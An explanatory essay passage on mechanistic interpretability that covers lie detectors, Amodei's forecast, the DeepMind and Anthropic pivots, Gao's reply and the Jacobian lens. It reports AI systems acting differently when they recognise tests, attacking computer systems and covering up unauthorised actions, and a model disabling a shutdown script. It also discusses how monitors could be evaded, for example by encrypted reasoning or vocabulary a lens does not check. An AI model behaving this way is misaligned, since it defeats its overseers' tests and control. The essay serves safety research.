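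Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. Interpretability researchers assume that features correspond to directions, that mechanisms are in particular parts of a network, that only a few features matter at once, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory could define these assumptions precisely and establish when training makes them true.

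That would substantially strengthen the optimistic case, because no one has yet proved why circuits should be easier to find in trained networks than in the worst case. Theorists might do so, but they might also find that the assumptions hold only in some networks, which would at least warn researchers where their tools will fail.

Different models often learn similar representations, and the similarity tends to grow as models get larger and better. If their mechanisms are also similar, explaining one model could save much of the work of explaining the next. But how similar two models appear depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

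So far, interpretability has probably contributed more to the theory than it has gained from it. For example, the waves found in modular-addition networks prompted mathematical work on why training produces them. Interpretability researchers would find a formal definition of a feature very useful, but Simon and colleagues still list it as an open problem. They expect theorists to be able to solve the problems on their list within the next decade.

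### What counts as a belief

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their definition of explanation from philosophy. Williams and colleagues argue that philosophers can also help researchers divide networks into parts, work out what features represent, and detect deception.

Some of this help consists of separating questions that people confuse. Researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside a network and for what the pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether a model represents its user's age is also a separate question from whether it does so with one neuron or many.

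Philosophers influenced an experiment in research on detecting when models lie. The idea is to infer what a model believes from its activations, then compare that with its output. Two teams trained detectors that could distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. One team described this as extracting the model's "internal belief".

The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised two objections. First, the detectors did not generalise reliably. A detector trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" might have learned to recognise familiar pairs of words, and would then make mistakes on "Paris is not in France". Second, information inside a system counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour. A tree's rings record its age, but the tree doesn't use them to guide its behaviour.

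Interpretability researchers Marks and Tegmark responded to both points. They assembled new sets of statements to test generalisation, then changed the relevant activations to see whether the model's outputs changed accordingly. The philosophers' criticism preceded these better experiments, though other researchers might have thought of the tests without it, since interventions were already common in the field.

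Work on introspection followed a similar course. Early studies tested only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. But a model can report accurately without examining itself, because its training data contains a lot of information about similar models. The philosopher Long suggested controlling for this, and later worked with interpretability researchers on a stricter test. The test measured whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. If both models predict that behaviour equally well, the first model's success is not evidence that it has special access to its own workings.

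These contributions make it harder to mistake a detector for a tool that reads a model's thoughts, or a model's good guess about itself for introspection. They don't provide a method for finding the algorithm behind an answer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability researchers still rarely draw on philosophy.

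## Whether understanding can arrive while it is still useful

New ideas can take decades to pay off, and AI systems may become very powerful long before then. Even if a full account of a large network is possible, it could come too late to help anyone judge whether such a system is safe. Much of the current disagreement about mechanistic interpretability is about whether it will succeed in time.

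People who agree about neural networks can still disagree about whether to study them this way, because they expect dangerously powerful AI at different times. Suppose two researchers accept the earlier assumptions that there is a 50% chance a full account is possible and, if it is, thirty years in which to find it. One expects dangerously powerful AI in five years and the other in twenty. The first should put the chance of having a full account by then at about 8% (50% × 5 ÷ 30), and the second at 33%.

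### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very probably find a wide range of problems in an advanced model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on researchers achieving this within five to ten years.

An MRI for AI would give us less than full understanding. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how every cell works. But the AI scan would have to cover the whole model, since a problem could be anywhere.

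Recent results encouraged Amodei. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had begun to trace circuits. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which helped to activate "Austin". In another experiment, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams identified it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Amodei acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be 3%.

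Amodei worried that AI would advance faster than interpretability. He thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be at least two years before the MRI he forecast for 2030 to 2035. He called for more interpretability researchers, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. He thought the controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. That would hardly close the gap unless interpretability also sped up, but he stressed that partial progress would help too.

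At the end of 2026, it is too early to say whether the forecast was wrong. Anthropic has not yet reached its nearer goal, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Lindsey reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's bet also assumed that interpretability would stay on its "current trajectory", but Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed direction.

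### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's team was the first to change course. In its December 2025 announcement, Nanda, Smith and colleagues advise researchers to start with a problem that matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The next steps they recommend are to find a task on today's models that stands in for that problem and to try the simplest methods first.

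The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, where the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. The researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user. They subtracted the difference from the model's activations while it took the tests again, and the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

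The day after the announcement, Nanda said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless for this. SAEs, which he and his colleagues had spent much of 2024 studying, did no better than the simple subtraction.

The DeepMind team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The obstacles it lists include superposition across layers, persistent errors in SAE reconstructions, and other parts of a network taking over when researchers ablate one. Networks designed to be readable, such as weight-sparse transformers, show no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most advanced models. Most existing techniques also struggle when large models reason at length and act in complicated environments, which is the behaviour that now matters most.

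The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly values work that would be useful within two to five, in case AGI comes that soon. It accepts that people who are confident of much longer timelines won't fully share its urgency. But it would want frequent tests on practical tasks even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks researchers fool themselves without such tests.

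One commenter on the announcement objected that this way of thinking steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and the commenter doubted that it would have helped them to consider only plans likely to work within ten years. In reply to a similar objection, the team says that undirected research might produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it, but they think it already gets more than its share of attention because researchers enjoy it.

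Anthropic's team explained its own change a year later, mostly citing what models are now doing. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning, or chain of thought, may be less informative than it used to be. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore prioritizes work that should help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

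Neither team calls full understanding impossible. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment, and it doesn't want all such research to stop. The Anthropic team says only that a complete account has proven difficult. Nanda himself sounds more pessimistic. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. This is compatible with DeepMind's position, since seeing no path to a goal doesn't rule it out.

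### Gao's reply

Leo Gao defended the ambitious approach the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he says is his own opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's team. He concedes that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible". He and DeepMind's team nearly agree on that question, but they differ over whether the possible benefits justify the attempt.

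Gao argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. He compares the alternative to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. Someone who does this doesn't know why the fix works, so they can't tell when it will stop working.

The subtraction that worked on Sonnet 4.5 could fail in this way. If a later model recognised tests through a different internal mechanism, subtracting the same kind of difference might do nothing. The model would score 0% again, and its developers might trust that score. People who knew how models recognise tests would have a better idea of what to check.

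If AGI comes soon, the DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models. It also points out that much of what interpretability researchers learn doesn't transfer to new models, and that it is hard to predict what will.

Gao also argues that mechanistic understanding makes it easier to tell a true explanation from a false one, and he uses debugging as an example. Programmers who print a few values as a program runs get only a little information each time, and it is sometimes misleading. When they use a debugger to inspect the program's internal state, they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Similarly, a model's good behaviour in 1,000 tests is consistent both with good intentions and with waiting until nobody is watching.

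This applies even to pragmatic interpretability's best example. Misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 may have risen to 8% because the model no longer represented the situation as a possible test, or because the subtraction damaged something else, such as its caution. Nanda, Smith and colleagues call this kind of side effect a core difficulty. Researchers could subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. The first explanation would lose most of its support if it did, and become much more believable if it didn't, though other explanations would remain.

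So Gao is right that behaviour alone can leave the important question unanswered, but answering it may not require explaining the whole network. It would be enough to explain how the model recognises tests and how that affects its choices.

A commenter who agreed with Gao said that many safety methods find a warning signal and then use it to improve the model. If developers train a model until a detector stops reacting, they may only have taught it to avoid the detector. The commenter thought that people who understood the cause of a problem could fix that cause directly, and that deeper understanding would be harder for models to evade. Another commenter described the worst case, in which a model encrypts its thoughts so that a simple monitor can't read them.

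The first commenter also thought that ambitious work could plausibly succeed in time, because AI may do much of the work and powerful AI may be more than a few years away. In this view, research is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, even if its results look very limited now, which is a reasonable standard for someone who expects to have that long.

Gao's plan is gradual. He thinks that by improving their measures and methods, researchers could produce a readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and that studying it would teach them how to make a readable GPT-2. He doesn't say when this would reach the most advanced models, so his essay makes a better case for trying than for expecting success soon.

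### The Jacobian lens

Some tools give people information about a model's internal state without a full account of the mechanism. One is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers used to look for a shared workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as replacing all of a model's later layers with J, the grid of average effects. The product of J and a layer's residual stream, h, stands in for the final residual stream, and the researchers convert it into a score for every token in the same way that the model does after its last layer:

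lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where "norm" rescales the list of numbers, W contains one list for each token, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that sum to one.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. But J can change the result: if the residual stream is h = (2, 1) and J has the rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 2), then J × h = (1, 4), ignoring the rescaling.

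| Token | Its list in W | Logit lens score | Jacobian lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| halfway | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| done | (0, 1) | 1 | 4 |

The logit lens ranks "car" first, while the Jacobian lens ranks "done" first because the later layers, on average, transform this activation in a way that makes the model more likely to say "done".

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But in the middle layers, the lens listed words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, it sometimes listed "fake" or "fictional", and ablating those directions could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, it listed "secretly" and "trick". Researchers can use the lens to notice words they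 were not looking for, whereas to find the test-awareness direction by subtraction, they had to suspect test awareness and write two suitable prompts.

The lens is limited to single tokens, is noisy in the early layers, and misses much of what a model does. The researchers report that when they suppressed the lens's directions, the model still produced fluent text and drew many automatic inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. A harmful habit that worked automatically might never appear in the list.

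Measuring only small changes is another weakness. If a neuron's total is −1 and its ReLU outputs zero, raising the total by 0.01 has no effect, but raising it by 2 would turn the neuron on. The averaging can also go wrong. If a change raises a word's score by 0.5 at 99 positions but lowers it by 60 at one noisy position, the average change is about −0.1, which has the wrong sign.

In October 2026, Anthropic described preliminary work on an improved version, the J++ lens, that addresses the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort each layer's activations into clusters, calculate a separate grid for each cluster, and combine the grids using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard clusters that give poor results. In their tests, the new version was better at finding the intermediate concepts the model used in its reasoning.

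The method may not work equally well on every model. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much smaller, older model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, cautions that the space of concepts the lens finds is at best a useful approximation of the model's own.

*Anthropic's J-Lens a Research Engineer's Analysis* found that monitoring a model this way adds almost no overhead while the model is generating text, as long as the monitor checks only a small dictionary of words. Someone has to choose those words in advance, so a monitor that checks for "secretly" and "trick" could miss "covertly".

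### Steps or substitutes

Whether such tools lead towards mechanistic understanding depends on how people use them. For the question about Dallas, a lens might list "Texas" in a middle layer. Researchers could replace the direction for "Texas" with the one for "California" and see whether the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If it did, they would know one intermediate value in the computation and where to find it. They would still have to work out how earlier layers got from "Dallas" to "Texas" and how later ones got from "Texas" to "Austin".

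The lens is a step towards a mechanistic explanation if someone goes on to trace those connections, because it narrows the search. Someone who only wants an alarm when "trick" appears can use the lens instead of such an explanation, and it may work well.

Tools that produce whole sentences are further from the mechanism. Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) present natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction. The method resembles an SAE with text in place of the list of features. The researchers report that the descriptions became more informative during training.

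*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description, and that the first model can describe thoughts the monitored model never had. The training method makes such false descriptions a real risk. For example, a description might correctly mention Paris but add that the monitored model is nervous. If the second model ignores that remark when it rebuilds the activation, the remark doesn't make the result less accurate, so training does little to remove it. Researchers could test such remarks by intervening in the network, as they would test any other explanation.

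According to the same critique, the pragmatic approach selects for the wrong research. If interpretability methods have to compete with simpler ones on practical tasks, those that win will survive, whether or not they produce understanding. One of the DeepMind team's own examples shows how strong the simple methods can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought, saw that the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority, and told it that shutdown came first, after which it always complied.

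They didn't need to look inside the network, and spending months tracing circuits would have been wasteful. But their method relied on the model writing out its reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, researchers will have more need of methods that look inside the network, even though those methods work less well for this kind of problem today.

### A moving target

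Models are changing while researchers try to explain them. The DeepMind team notes that current systems depend more on long conversations, tools and the random choice of words, which makes their algorithms more complex. Most circuit methods explain one token at a time. If tracing a token took an hour, a response of 10,000 tokens would take about five years of full-time work. Researchers could concentrate on a few decisive tokens, but they would first have to find them. Because word choice is partly random, the same prompt could also produce a different response next time.

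Long written reasoning helps because it breaks a hard problem into short steps that people can read. Silent reasoning removes those readable steps and leaves more to explain inside the network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Whether explanations can catch up depends mainly on growth rates. Suppose explaining today's best model takes 100 units of work and researchers complete ten in the first year. For the table, we assume that everything they learn carries over to later models.

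| Work needed for the best model | Work completed each year | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 units | Stays at 10 units | After 10 years |
| Stays at 100 units | Doubles every year | In year 4 |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every year | Never (always below 10%) |
| Doubles every year | Triples every year | In year 8 |

In the third row, researchers produce far more each year but never explain more than a tenth of the best model. They could eventually explain today's model, which would be a major scientific achievement, but by then people would be relying on much more complex ones.

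AI agents could speed up interpretability, but they also speed up the development of new models. If they double the pace of both, researchers will be no closer to catching up. Premise (4), that more time, people and ideas would be enough, therefore also requires explanations to accumulate faster than the amount of work left to explain grows, if the aim is to understand the best models of the day. Slower development of new models would help, and so would discoveries that apply to many models at once, which is why Gao's argument about generality matters so much here.

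Carrying over old explanations also matters less than one might expect. If researchers in the last row had to start again with each year's model, they would catch up in year 9 instead of year 8, because most of the work comes in the latest years. For researchers in the third row, starting again would halve their share to 5%.

The Jacobian lens largely avoids this race, because researchers can recalculate it for a new model from about 1,000 prompts. Such tools therefore appeal to teams that need results within 18 months. These teams still have to check that the lens works on each new model, and the list of words it produces doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.
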